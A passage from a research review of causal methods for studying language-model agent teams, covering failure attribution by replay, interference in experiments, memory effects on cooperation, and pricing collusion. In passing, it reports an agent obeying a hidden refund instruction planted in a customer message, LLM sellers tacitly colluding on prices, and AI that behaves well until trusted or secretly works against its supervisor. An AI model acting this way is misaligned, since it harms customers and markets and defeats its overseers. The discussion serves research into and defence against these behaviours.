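| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 44.5% | 6.7% |

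CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). On short programs, rewriting the whole answer worked much better, but it made larger edits. On school maths, requiring the agent to log its steps in a fixed format lowered its initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

The results for the two web tasks need particular caution. CausalFlow used a language model to predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded, rather than rerunning the agent. When the researchers checked 30 repairs from each set by hand, they judged 90.9% of the web-question repairs and 86.2% of the medical ones to be correct. The model proposing corrections was also given the right answer and instructed not to use it directly. Without the answer, results fell by 6 percentage points on medical browsing and 21 on web questions. If the 21-point drop is comparable with the 21.9%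 in the table, almost none of the web-question repairs would remain.

A repaired run also doesn't prove that the changed step was at fault, because language models are random and a rerun may succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset on which unguided reruns repaired 6.90% of failures. Suppose every rerun had a 7% chance of success, whatever the correction. Three tries at one step would then have a probability of 1 − 0.93³, or about 0.20, of producing at least one success. With three tries at each of nine steps, that probability would be 0.86, so most failed runs would appear to have a responsible step. The actual chance of a lucky success varies between runs, and some programs give the same result every time, but a study that reports repairs should also report how often the same number of unedited reruns succeeds.

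Even when a repair succeeds for reasons other than luck, the repaired step may not be where the error began. If one agent enters the wrong date and another later fails to check it, fixing the second agent's step will save the run. *ReplayRCA* scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it fixes the run, and notes that the step identified need not be the earliest cause.

### One replay algorithm in full

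For a failed run, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model make the same decision again, which may produce a different action because the model's output is random. This avoids having to invent a correction.

1. Choose a step k and rebuild exactly what the agent had in front of it: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all earlier messages. Every action before step k stays as it was.
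2. Let the model choose again at step k and continue to the end. It also makes all of its later decisions again.
3. Do this K times and score each ending, preferably with a fixed rule such as "the agent issued a refund it should not have".
4. Calculate the share of bad endings and how far it differs from the original outcome, with a confidence interval for each.
5. Repeat for every step. The "point of commitment" is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero.

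Shah's example is a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. With invented numbers, 50 continuations from each step might end like this:

| Step chosen again | Bad endings out of 50 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30 | 0.40 |
| Decide to refund | 30 | 0.40 |
| Issue the refund | 50 | 0 |
| Write a confirmation | 50 | 0 |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as deciding to refund only because restarting a run at the lookup also repeats the decision. The method therefore picks the latest step at which restarting has an effect. Here that step is the decision, since restarting after it no longer helps.

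This example takes 4 × 50 = 200 continuations, and a run with 50 steps would take 2,500. Shah doesn't recommend a value for K or report any costs. With K = 50, the 95% interval for a share of 0.60 runs from 0.46 to 0.72, which is narrow enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

The choice of K can also change which step the method identifies. Suppose that when the agent writes the confirmation, it has a 5% chance of noticing the mistake and reversing the refund. Fifty continuations would contain two or three reversals on average, usually too few for the interval to exclude zero. A thousand would contain about 50, and the method would identify the confirmation as the point of commitment. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

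Having the agent choose again shows where the run went wrong but not why. Shah provides four other interventions for finding the cause: forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history and switching to another model. In the refund case, deleting the hidden instruction from the history and rerunning the decision would show whether the instruction caused the refund.

Shah tested the method only on small artificial models in which the right answer was known. It found the decisive step in them, but these tests don't give an accuracy figure comparable to AgentLocate's 38.1%. The two methods also define the decisive step differently. If a wrong date at step 2 and a missed check at step 5 could each have been corrected, the decisive step is step 2 under the Who&When definition but step 5 under Shah's rule.

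### Is the replayed run the same run?

Replay methods assume that a restored run is in the same condition as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from a benchmark in which agents use tools that sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. The actions came from a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment.

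| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the position of the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A program draws its random numbers in order from a fixed sequence. The live run had already used some of them, but the saved state didn't record how many, so every restored copy started again from the beginning of the sequence. The copies agreed with one another because they all had the same error, so comparing only copies would not have revealed it. Rebuilding the state by replaying all the earlier steps also removed the differences between the copies and the live run, because the replay draws the same numbers again.

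How much this matters depends on the question. If the copies and the live run had used unrelated random numbers, about 45% and 84% of the states should have differed, close to the 38% and 83% observed. So a restored copy behaved roughly like a fresh attempt from the same point. That is enough for Shah's method, which compares shares of bad endings. But finding out whether a particular run would have succeeded with one step changed requires the copy to use the same random numbers as that run. For the coding agent described at the start, a lookup leads to success 70% of the time on a fresh task but would have rescued only 46% of runs that had failed without one.

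The test does not show that any published attribution is wrong. The script retried failed tool calls, and the final grade was the same in every comparison. The test used no language model, so the effect on a model's choices remains unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp complain that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and the pipeline behind *Who&When Pro*, reports a measured comparison of this kind.

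Finding the step is also harder when the language model runs on a company's servers, because the same request can produce different replies. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, the replies differed in all four comparisons, whereas on a system they controlled, the replies matched in all 34. With hosted models, researchers may therefore only be able to compare averages over many runs.

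As with C3, restoring the conversation doesn't undo what an agent has done to its environment. If an agent has deleted a file and an analyst removes the deletion only from the agent's messages, the file is still missing when the agent continues. This mismatch between the agent's history and its environment may never occur in practice. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the replay has to start before it. Shah's demonstrations avoid the problem by using simulated tools, and real tools with side effects are out of scope.

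### When several steps are at fault

The Who&When task assumes that each failure has one decisive step, but many failures have no such step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* searched failures from τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, for a step after which success was impossible. Replay could verify one in only 11.1% of these failures. In another benchmark, TRAIL, 81.1% of 143 logs contained more than one marked error, with an average of about four. *Who&When Pro* can't be used to test how well a method handles failures with several errors, because each run contains only one planted error.

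Under this definition, a run has no decisive step if either of two errors would have been enough to ruin it, just as the but-for test finds no cause of the forest fire. CausalFlow would also find none, unless the agent happened to avoid the second error when it continued.

If the failure needed both errors, correcting either one would have prevented it. Shah tests this case with a model in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. Restarting at the first step repeats both choices, so the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Restarting at the second step leaves the first error in place, so the run fails with probability 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to more than 1, and the point-of-commitment rule selects only the second step, although both steps are equally at fault.

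Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, with steps held at their actual values in place of agents joining a team. Each faulty step gets

½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

and the algorithm's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The equal split is sensible here, but it takes many more runs. For a 20-step log with 50 continuations per value, a single order needs about 1,000 continuations, and the method samples many orders.

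The calculation also holds later actions fixed while earlier ones change. For example, if a new lookup returns a different customer's order, the agent still refunds the original one. In a long agent run, many of these combinations would make no sense, and it's unclear what a share of responsibility based on them would mean. Shah's artificial model avoids this problem because its steps don't depend on each other's content.

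*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) instead measures how often the agent still succeeds when restarted from each point in a run, without any correction. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time from the start, 40% after step 2 and never after step 6. The two drops show a developer where the run got worse, without assuming that a single step caused the failure. But the size of a drop doesn't measure how much that step is to blame. If the error at step 6 would have ruined any run, its drop is only 40 points because the error at step 2 had already halved the chance of success.

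## How can the effect of a change be measured when agents affect one another?

Finding the step that ruined a run helps a developer repair that run, but deciding whether to give every agent a new tool or a longer memory requires knowing the average effect of the change. The usual way to measure that effect is a randomised trial, and the standard analysis assumes that the agents don't affect one another.

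Statisticians usually express this assumption with potential outcomes. Let Y_i(1) be what agent i would earn with the tool and Y_i(0) what it would earn without it. The trial gives the tool to a random half of the agents and compares the two groups' average earnings. But writing Y_i(1) as a single number assumes that agent i would earn the same whoever else has the tool. This is the main part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption". When it fails, which is called interference, agent i's earnings depend on everyone's assignment, Y_i(z_1, …, z_n). With ten agents, each then has 2^10 = 1,024 potential outcomes instead of two.

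In a market, one seller's price changes another's sales, and in a conversation, one agent's message is the next agent's input. This kind of interference can also occur through shared data. Companies often compare two recommendation algorithms by randomly assigning users to them, but both algorithms may learn from the same clicks. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that the simple difference between the two groups is then a biased estimate of the effect of switching every user from one algorithm to the other.

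### A tool that helps each agent but not the market

In an invented example, a trading agent earns 10, plus 5 if it has a new tool, minus 5 times the share of the other agents that have the tool.

| Share of other agents with the tool | Earnings with the tool | Earnings without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 |
| Half | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| All | 10 | 5 |

A trial that gives the tool to half the traders in a large market finds a gain of about 5. Yet if everyone gets the tool, everyone earns 10, the same as before. The trial's estimate is right for a trader whose rivals have already made their choices, but wrong for a platform deciding whether to give the tool to everyone. A trial with more traders would only estimate the 5 more precisely. The trial's data wouldn't reveal the problem, because every trader in it faces nearly the same share of rivals with the tool.

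Hudgens and Halloran gave the standard definitions in 2008, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarises. The direct effect comes from changing one agent's treatment while everyone else's stays fixed. The indirect or spillover effect comes from changing the others' treatment while the agent's own stays fixed. The total effect combines them:

Y(1, all) − Y(0, none) = [Y(1, all) − Y(0, all)] + [Y(0, all) − Y(0, none)]

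Here the first entry is the agent's own treatment and the second is how many of the other agents have the tool. In the example, the direct effect is 10 − 5 = 5, the spillover effect is 5 − 10 = −5 and the total effect is 0. Without interference, the spillover effect would be zero, so the total effect would equal the direct effect.

The overall effect compares the average earnings of whole groups under two ways of assigning the tool. *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2021) notes that policymakers usually care most about this effect. In the example, it is zero whatever share of traders gets the tool, because the tool only moves money from some traders to others. The traders here never change their strategies. If they did, the spillover would also include equilibrium responses like those in the job market.

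### Randomising groups

The simplest remedy is to randomise whole groups. A researcher could run 20 separate markets, equip every agent in ten of them and none in the other ten, and find that the average outcome is 10 in both sets. This method works only if the markets don't affect one another, and it doesn't separate the direct effect from the spillover.

It also needs many more agents. If outcomes within a group of m agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent agents. With groups of eight and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 4.5, so 360 agents provide only as much information as 80 independent ones.

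Another design first randomly assigns each market a share of agents to treat, say 25% or 75%, and then randomly chooses which agents in that market get the tool. In the example, agents without the tool earn 8.75 in the 25% markets and 6.25 in the 75% markets, a spillover of −2.5. Agents with the tool earn 5 more than those without it in both kinds of market. The analysis usually assumes that spillovers depend only on the share of agents treated, not on which ones. To predict what happens at 0% or 100%, the researcher must also assume that the trend continues. If there is no spillover, the design can be less efficient than randomising individuals. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) analyses this loss of efficiency.

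When agents can't be separated into groups, a researcher can model who is exposed to whom. Suppose each trader deals with two others and independently gets the tool with probability 1/2. The platform wants to compare traders who have the tool, and whose partners both have it, with traders who lack it and whose partners both lack it. Each situation has probability 1/8, so about three quarters of the traders contribute nothing directly to the comparison. With ten partners each, the probability of each situation falls to 1/2,048. Exposure models can also use the intermediate cases, but the estimate then depends on the model, and a missing link between two traders can bias it.

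Simulated agents make group randomisation easier, because a researcher can restart the same market as often as the budget allows. However, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, argue against counting every agent in a simulation as a separate observation. They had eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and gave each copy a short personality questionnaire before and after. In total across five traits, these copies' scores shifted by about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had the same instructions but no discussion. This held in both scenarios tested.

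However, copies that wrote alone for as long also shifted by about 0.7 points more. The remaining difference of about 0.2 could be due to chance. So most of the shift seems to come from producing text, and an agent that drifts on its own is still independent of its neighbours. The better reason to count each group once is that its members have read one another's messages. Zheng and colleagues point out that with three runs per condition, an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.10.

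### Changing what agents remember

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model play repeated games in which each player is tempted to defect but all do better if all cooperate. They ran seven models on four games for up to 500 rounds, varying how many past rounds the players could see. Longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 50.8% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 6.9% when it saw 80.

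To test whether the record's length or its content was responsible, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Llama's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, averaged over three runs. The other four models showed smaller increases, the largest in Llama 4 Scout (2.2% to 87.9%) and the smallest in Mistral 7B (34.8% to 45.4%). Only the record persists in the game, so this edit avoids the mismatch between history and environment that can spoil a replay.

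Prompt length alone can't explain these results, but the edit both hides real defections and adds fake cooperation. Llama already reached 50.8% when it saw only two real rounds and no invented ones. Hiding the old record may therefore account for about half of the rise and the fake cooperation for the rest, although the prompts in that comparison also differ in length.

Each model played a copy of itself, so a player could also have cooperated more because its partner did. A separate experiment helps distinguish the two influences by pairing a player that saw two rounds (short memory) with one that saw 80 (long memory). Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when both players had short memories and 9.5% when both had long ones. In mixed pairs, the short-memory player cooperated 38.0% of the time and the long-memory player 17.7%. The spillover from a partner's long memory, given a short-memory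 player, is 38.0 − 51.2 = −13.2 points. The direct effect of a player's own long memory, given a long-memory partner, is 9.5 − 38.0 = −28.5 points. The table applies the same calculation to the published averages for all five models.

| Model | Direct effect | Spillover effect | Total effect | Gap within mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −28.5 | −13.2 | −41.7 | −20.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −18.9 | −6.4 | −25.3 | −17.0 |
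| Llama 4 Scout | −30.3 | −12.9 | −43.2 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26.1 | −19.9 | −46.0 | −19.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.9 | +2.9 | −3.0 | −10.3 |

Comparing only the two players within mixed pairs would have given less than half of the total effect for Llama 3.3 and more than three times the total effect for Mistral. These figures are rough because there were only three runs per setting. The short-memory agent was also always player 1, so any difference between the two roles would distort them.

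The researchers also varied the number of long-memory players in a three-player game. With GPT-OSS-20B, average cooperation was 47.4% when no player had a long memory, 28.2% with one such player, 15.9% with two and 21.2% with three. With Llama 4 Scout, it rose from 82.6% with none to 88.7% with one and 90.1% with two, then fell to 45.8% with three. Someone who had tested only the first three mixtures with Llama 4 Scout would have expected no harm from giving every player a long memory. The 45.8% figure varied widely between runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to test a full rollout directly where possible.

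### Changing the partner

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 32 models solved mazes alone and in pairs. In the paired version, each agent saw a copy of a 6-by-6 maze with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. A model working alone got both partial copies, so it had the same information as the pair. Each model attempted 100 mazes alone and 100 with a copy of itself.

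Nearly all of the models did worse at solving mazes in pairs than alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first, and neither corrected the mismatch at first. Both o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, but their results in pairs differed greatly. o3 began by proposing a clear notation, while GPT-4.1 mini did not.

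That observation doesn't prove that the opening message made the difference, so they also intervened on it. They let a strong model begin a conversation with a weaker one, froze the first two, four, six or eight turns, and then had the weaker model replace the strong one. Starting with the strong model closed much of the gap. In causal terms, this is a spillover from one agent's early messages to the pair's later behavior, which testing each model alone could not have detected.

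### Experiments on prices

Several studies test whether language models that set prices for competing sellers keep those prices high without being told to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied which agents competed in a simulated market. The table gives final prices relative to the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium price for a single round.

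| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32B and 14B) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Making one of two agents short-sighted removed more than half of the excess, because the patient agent could no longer rely on its rival to keep prices high. Extrapolating from the number of sellers is also risky, since prices rose when a third seller joined the first two and fell only with four or five.

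In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated an experiment by Fish and colleagues that compared two wordings of the sellers' instructions. Both told the sellers to maximise long-run profit, but only one mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales. Garra ran 21 two-seller markets with each wording for 300 periods, using DeepSeek-V3.1. Average prices were above the competitive level in 76% of markets without the mention of undercutting and 29% of markets with it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.00006), and the test correctly counted each market once.

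Garra then tested three remedies on whole markets. Warning the sellers in their prompts lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that chose prices at random had the strongest effect, lowering prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller.

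Fish and colleagues also intervened on the sellers' reasoning. As Garra describes it, they reset finished markets to an earlier point, replaced one agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war, and ran the markets again from there. Prices were significantly higher. This is better evidence that such worries affect prices than finding that agents with high prices often express them.

### Do simulated groups predict deployed ones?

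Whether a simulation measures the effect correctly depends partly on what its agents stand for. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) argues that if they stand for people, the results are correct "only by assumption", and that nobody can verify the assumption for a truly new treatment. Comparisons with human markets give some reason for concern. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models approached the competitive equilibrium less well than markets of people. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), more agents took part in the market than people did in a human experiment with the same set-up, but trade was concentrated among fewer sellers.

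This objection has less force if the same models will be deployed as agents, but their surroundings can still differ. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes a simulated market in which safety rules seemed to help a great deal, but most of the benefit depended on the software around the models. Strengthening the sellers' incentives also did not consistently change their profits. If agents in a simulation don't respond to profit, the simulation is weak evidence about how a rule would affect agents that do. Keppo and colleagues say deployments of language models for pricing are too recent to provide field data at scale. Their results suggest that experiments with identical sellers may overstate collusion in markets where firms use different systems.

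Perrault and Wilder (2026) warn in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that changing how a task is described can dramatically change whether current models cooperate. They propose experiments to find out why agents help one another, since the reason affects which behavior will carry over to new situations. For example, a researcher can vary whether the other agent will learn who helped it. If an agent stops helping when its help is secret, it was probably hoping for something in return. An agent that helps copies of itself because they share its goals should stop when their goals conflict with its own, whereas one that cares about the group should continue.

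Even a perfectly realistic test can measure a different quantity from a live trial, because users adapt too. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two models that draft emails. Both produce usable drafts for 90% of routine requests, but for difficult requests the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are often excellent, which encourages users to bring it harder problems. Of the 90 users of each model who make a second request, 80 of the new model's and 10 of the old model's make a difficult one. Averaged over the first and second rounds of requests, the new model succeeds 81% of the time and the old one 87%, although the new model is at least as good at both kinds of request.

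A company that looked only at the live average would keep the worse model. Reporting success separately for routine and difficult requests would avoid this. Longer conversations don't necessarily make such a trial more precise. In a simple model of the feedback between user and system, Li shows that the variance of the estimate falls with the number of turns when the feedback is weak but grows exponentially when it is strong. When feedback is strong, the company needs more users rather than more turns.

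## What would a research programme on causal methods for agents contain?

Several groups have proposed programmes that would combine causal models, experiments and training. The most ambitious comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group, which Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded in late 2020, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The group set out its plans in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a 2023 series of blog posts that was planned to cover agency, incentives, misspecified rewards, generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (an agent's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off).

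In the opening post, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues hoped for a theory of agency that would answer eight questions. These include how agents arise, how to recognise them and predict what they do, how people lose agency, and what ethical demands artificial agents might make. They also hoped to give regulators a better idea of what should count as sufficient evidence of safety.

By January 2026, the series had five posts, none with generalisation, fairness or corrigibility in its title. The last was *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (2023). The Causal Incentives Working Group's papers go further than the posts, and include a 2022 paper on how predictions can be unfair even when the training labels are fair, a 2023 paper on human control and corrigibility, and Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem on robust agents. The most progress has been in recognising agents and predicting their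 behaviour. Judging by the summaries on the group's publication list, which runs to 2024, no paper addresses the ethical demands of artificial agents or proposes a standard of evidence for regulators.

Causality has a much smaller part in the Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Hammond, Chan and colleagues call causal games a natural next step for studying goals that emerge in groups. Jørgensen and colleagues, including Hammond, used causal games for this 15 months later. Hammond, Chan and colleagues also ask for ways to divide blame among AI systems. Work on that had already begun, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes causal research on failures in language-model teams as increasingly coherent.

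Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius (2021), in *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, concentrated on training. In their main example, four traffic-light controllers try to reduce total traffic, but each sees only the roads next to it. Each controller has its own causal model, which specifies the observations it shares with its neighbours. They listed five directions for research:

- Agents could cope better with changing partners by attributing some of the noise in their observations to the partners' unknown policies.
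- Agents could tell one another what causes what, or use a causal model to decide when imitation will work.
- Agents with separate models could reason locally in areas such as healthcare and robotics.
- Agents could learn from old records even if nobody knows how the decisions in them were made.
- Agents could learn a causal model first and then plan with it.

The last direction now has some results. In the doctoral plan *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Briglia (2026) aims to find out when and why agents need causal reasoning. With one agent, using a learned causal model to filter out poor actions sped up learning and made exploration safer. With several agents, the gains shrank on tasks that required close cooperation, because each agent's model ignored the other agents. The first problem on Grimbly and colleagues' list therefore still limits progress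 on the last one. Briglia also calls current causal-modelling software a computational bottleneck and is developing a faster tool.

### Six steps from variables to deployment

The work these programmes describe can be arranged as a chain, in which each step uses the results of the one before.

| Step | Input | Successful result | Skills and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose variables | A specific question and some logs | Messages coded the same way have the same effect | Knowledge of the task; full transcripts |
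| Draw and test the diagram | The variables and the rules on who sees what | Editing a variable changes only what is downstream of it | Causal modelling; the ability to edit inputs |
| Predict the response | The diagram and the agents' supposed goals | A written forecast that some results would contradict | Statistics and game theory |
| Run the intervention | The forecast and separate copies of the team | The result fits the forecast and not its rivals | Experimental design; a test environment and a computing budget |
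| Change training or rules | A tested effect worth having | Behaviour improves on an independent measure | Engineering; control of training, prompts or permissions |
| Check after deployment | The forecast and live records | The effect lasts as users and other agents adapt | Monitoring; live data, perhaps from several companies |

A failure at any step is a reason to return to an earlier one. Most of the theorems concern the second and third steps, and most of the experiments concern the fourth and fifth. The last step may be the hardest to organise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that developers may need to test their agents together but be unwilling to share commercially sensitive information. It suggests that governments could help coordinate such tests.

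### Choosing variables for agents that write text

In Déletang and colleagues' maze, the floor and the pill are obvious variables. A language-model agent reads and writes paragraphs, which people can summarise in many ways, so critics can reasonably ask what the nodes of its causal diagram would be.

A researcher can start with variables that software already records and that need little interpretation, such as orders, prices, tool calls and who received which message. The meaning of a message is harder to code, but the consistency condition from causal abstraction can be used to check the coding. Suppose a researcher codes both "stock runs out on Friday" and "please hurry" as urgent. If an agent pays for express delivery 60% of the time after the first message and 30% after the second, urgency has no single effect. The researcher should use two variables, one for deadlines and one for pleas.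 If the rates are nearly equal, one variable may be enough, though it should also be tested on new wordings.

It must also be possible to change each variable separately. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent that wants more bicycles in the world and another that wants fewer. If each agent's utility were a node, the two nodes would be linked by logic rather than cause and effect. They therefore define utilities as functions of other variables. A diagram with separate nodes for unit price, quantity and total cost has a similar problem, because the total can't change while the other two stay fixed.

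There is some evidence that recorded variables are useful even when the text between them is hard to interpret. In the MONA loan experiment, the experimenters detected the effect of nationality on the ordinary agent's decisions by changing the recorded nationality, although the agent signalled nationality only through tone. They didn't need a variable for tone, but a diagram in which nationality affected decisions only through explicit mentions would have been wrong.

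### A project on purchasing agents

This invented project goes through all six steps. A company buys goods through two language-model agents. One, the scout, reads three suppliers' quotes and forwards two to the other, the buyer, which picks one. The company tells both agents in their prompts that it will judge them by the discount from the list price. It suspects it is overpaying, since a supplier can create a discount by raising its list price. It is considering judging the agents by the price paid instead.

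| Supplier | List price | Price offered | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| C | 118 | 98 | 20 |

**Variables.** The software records the list prices, the offers, the shortlist, the buyer's choice and the price paid. Each agent's scoring rule is part of the mechanism that determines its utility.

In the causal diagram, the quotes affect the shortlist, which affects the buyer's choice. The choice and the offers determine the price paid. No arrow runs directly from the quotes to the buyer's choice, because the buyer sees only the shortlist. To test whether the agents care about discounts, the researchers raise A's list price to 150 and change nothing else. A team that wants discounts should switch to A. As a control, they change only A's reference number, which should make no difference. They also shuffle the order of the quotes, and check separately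 that both agents can rank quotes by price and by discount when asked.

**Prediction.** A scout that selects for discounts forwards B and C, while one that selects for low prices forwards A and C. The buyer then picks whichever of the two it scores higher. The table gives the predicted price paid.

| | Buyer judged by discount | Buyer judged by price |
|---|---|---|
| Scout judged by discount | 100 | 98 |
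| Scout judged by price | 98 | 90 |

The predicted prices are the same if the scout anticipates what the buyer will do. Changing either agent's score alone saves 2, but changing both saves 10. Someone who tested the changes one at a time and added up the savings would expect to save only 4.

**Randomised test.** The researchers simulate 400 purchases, 100 for each cell of the table. The goods vary, but the pattern of quotes stays the same. Every run uses fresh copies of both agents and counts as one observation. The researchers then estimate the extra saving from changing both scores together, which should be 10 − 4 = 6. If the price paid has a standard deviation of 8 in each cell, the estimate has a standard error of √(4 × 8²/100) = 1.6, so the test could easily distinguish 6 from 0.

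The forecast could also be informative if it fails. If changing only the buyer's score saves 10, the buyer must be getting A's quote some other way, perhaps by asking the scout for it, and the diagram is missing an arrow. If the team pays 90 under every rule, it was already looking for low prices. If it pays 100 under every rule, the agents may be ignoring their scores.

If the forecast holds, the company changes both scores. It also tracks the total cost, including delivery and returns, in case the agents choose offers with low prices but high extra costs.

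After deployment, suppliers may respond to the new rule by moving charges into delivery fees, which a test with fixed quotes can't predict. If the departments use different suppliers, the company could switch them to the rule in random order and compare total costs. It could also repeat the list-price test on copies of the agents, without placing real orders.

The project doesn't require access to the model's weights. But it tests only one change in one small team, and a good result would not show that the agents seek low prices in every situation.

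### Can the diagrams stay small enough?

The purchasing diagram has five variables, so ten pairs might need an arrow. Fifty such teams would have 250 variables and 31,125 pairs. Software permissions rule out many direct arrows, since an agent can't respond to a message it can't receive. A diagram for one question can also leave out much of the system, as long as it keeps any common causes that would distort the answer if omitted.

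Another reply is to split the diagram, as Benthall and Lujan do for a consumer who decides how much to spend today and tomorrow. Savings are the only link between the two days, so each day can be analysed separately. Proofs and worked examples support this reply, but only for a single agent.

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses causal inference to decide which agents in a team of language models should communicate. In one maths problem, the method removed an analyst from a team of four, and a programmer that had previously read the analyst's answer still got the correct answer without it. This shows that a team can contain links it doesn't need for a particular problem, but not that a diagram of a large company's agents would be manageable.

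### Would plain testing do as well?

The purchasing company could run the same randomised test without drawing a diagram and get equally good estimates, because their accuracy comes from randomisation. Testing without a diagram can also find effects nobody predicted, such as the sudden fall in Llama 4 Scout's cooperation when Liu and colleagues gave all three players a long memory.

A diagram is more useful for deciding what to test. Ten changes that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and few companies could test them all. The purchasing diagram gives a reason to test the two new scores together. But an experienced engineer might have the same idea without a diagram, so this example is weak evidence for the formal theory.

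Everitt, Fox and colleagues make a stronger claim, that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. This has mathematical support, but it concerns incentives rather than behaviour. A company may not need to know the incentives if it can test the exact change it plans under the conditions in which it will make it. It needs them more when conditions will change or a realistic test would be dangerous, but its forecasts are also hardest to check in those cases.

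Researchers could directly test whether causal diagrams help by giving two groups the same agents and the same number of test runs, but letting only one group use the diagrams. Both groups would then forecast the effects of changes that neither had tested. If the diagrams didn't improve the forecasts, the effort of drawing them would be hard to justify.

### Principal-agent economics

Economists model delegation as a principal, such as an employer, giving a task to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't and may have different goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that this model fits language models that supervise other language models. They distinguish two problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. In adverse selection, the agent hides what it is like, as when a seller conceals that a car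 is defective. An AI system that behaves well until people trust it is an example. In moral hazard, the agent hides what it does, as when an employee avoids work or an AI system is already secretly working against its supervisor.

The standard remedy for moral hazard is to pay for results. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a gold miner's employer can't see how hard the miner works. A good result is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500. The probability of a good result is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 otherwise. With a fixed wage of zero, the miner doesn't work hard and the employer expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good result, the miner works hard and the employer expects 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433.

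A $30 bonus is enough, rather than the minimum of $100 they give, if the miner values every dollar equally and minds hard work as much as losing $10. Hard work raises the probability of getting the bonus by one third, so a $30 bonus adds $10 to the miner's expected pay. The general point still holds, since the smaller bonus would leave the employer even better off.

This framework overlaps with causal games. Hammond and colleagues, for instance, analyse Spence's job market, a standard example of hidden information, as a causal game. The main difference is that economics puts more emphasis on remedies, such as bonuses, audits, screening and reputation systems, while causal methods put more on testing what an agent is pursuing and tracing how a change spreads through a team.

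Rauba and colleagues respond to two objections to the economic approach. The first is that a supervisor could read everything its agents do. They reply that this takes substantial resources, that much of a model's computation is hard to interpret, and that a supervisor that checked everything would gain little by delegating. The second is that language models may not be rational. They reply that developers train and deploy these models to optimise objectives.

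Their paper reports no experiments, but Malenfant's study of moral hazard provides some evidence. Three models responded to their share of the reward almost exactly as predicted, but Fable 5 did not. This suggests that optimising an objective in training doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue the payoffs in its prompt. For the purchasing team, the company could use economics to choose a score, but it would still need the randomised test to find out whether the agents respond to that score.
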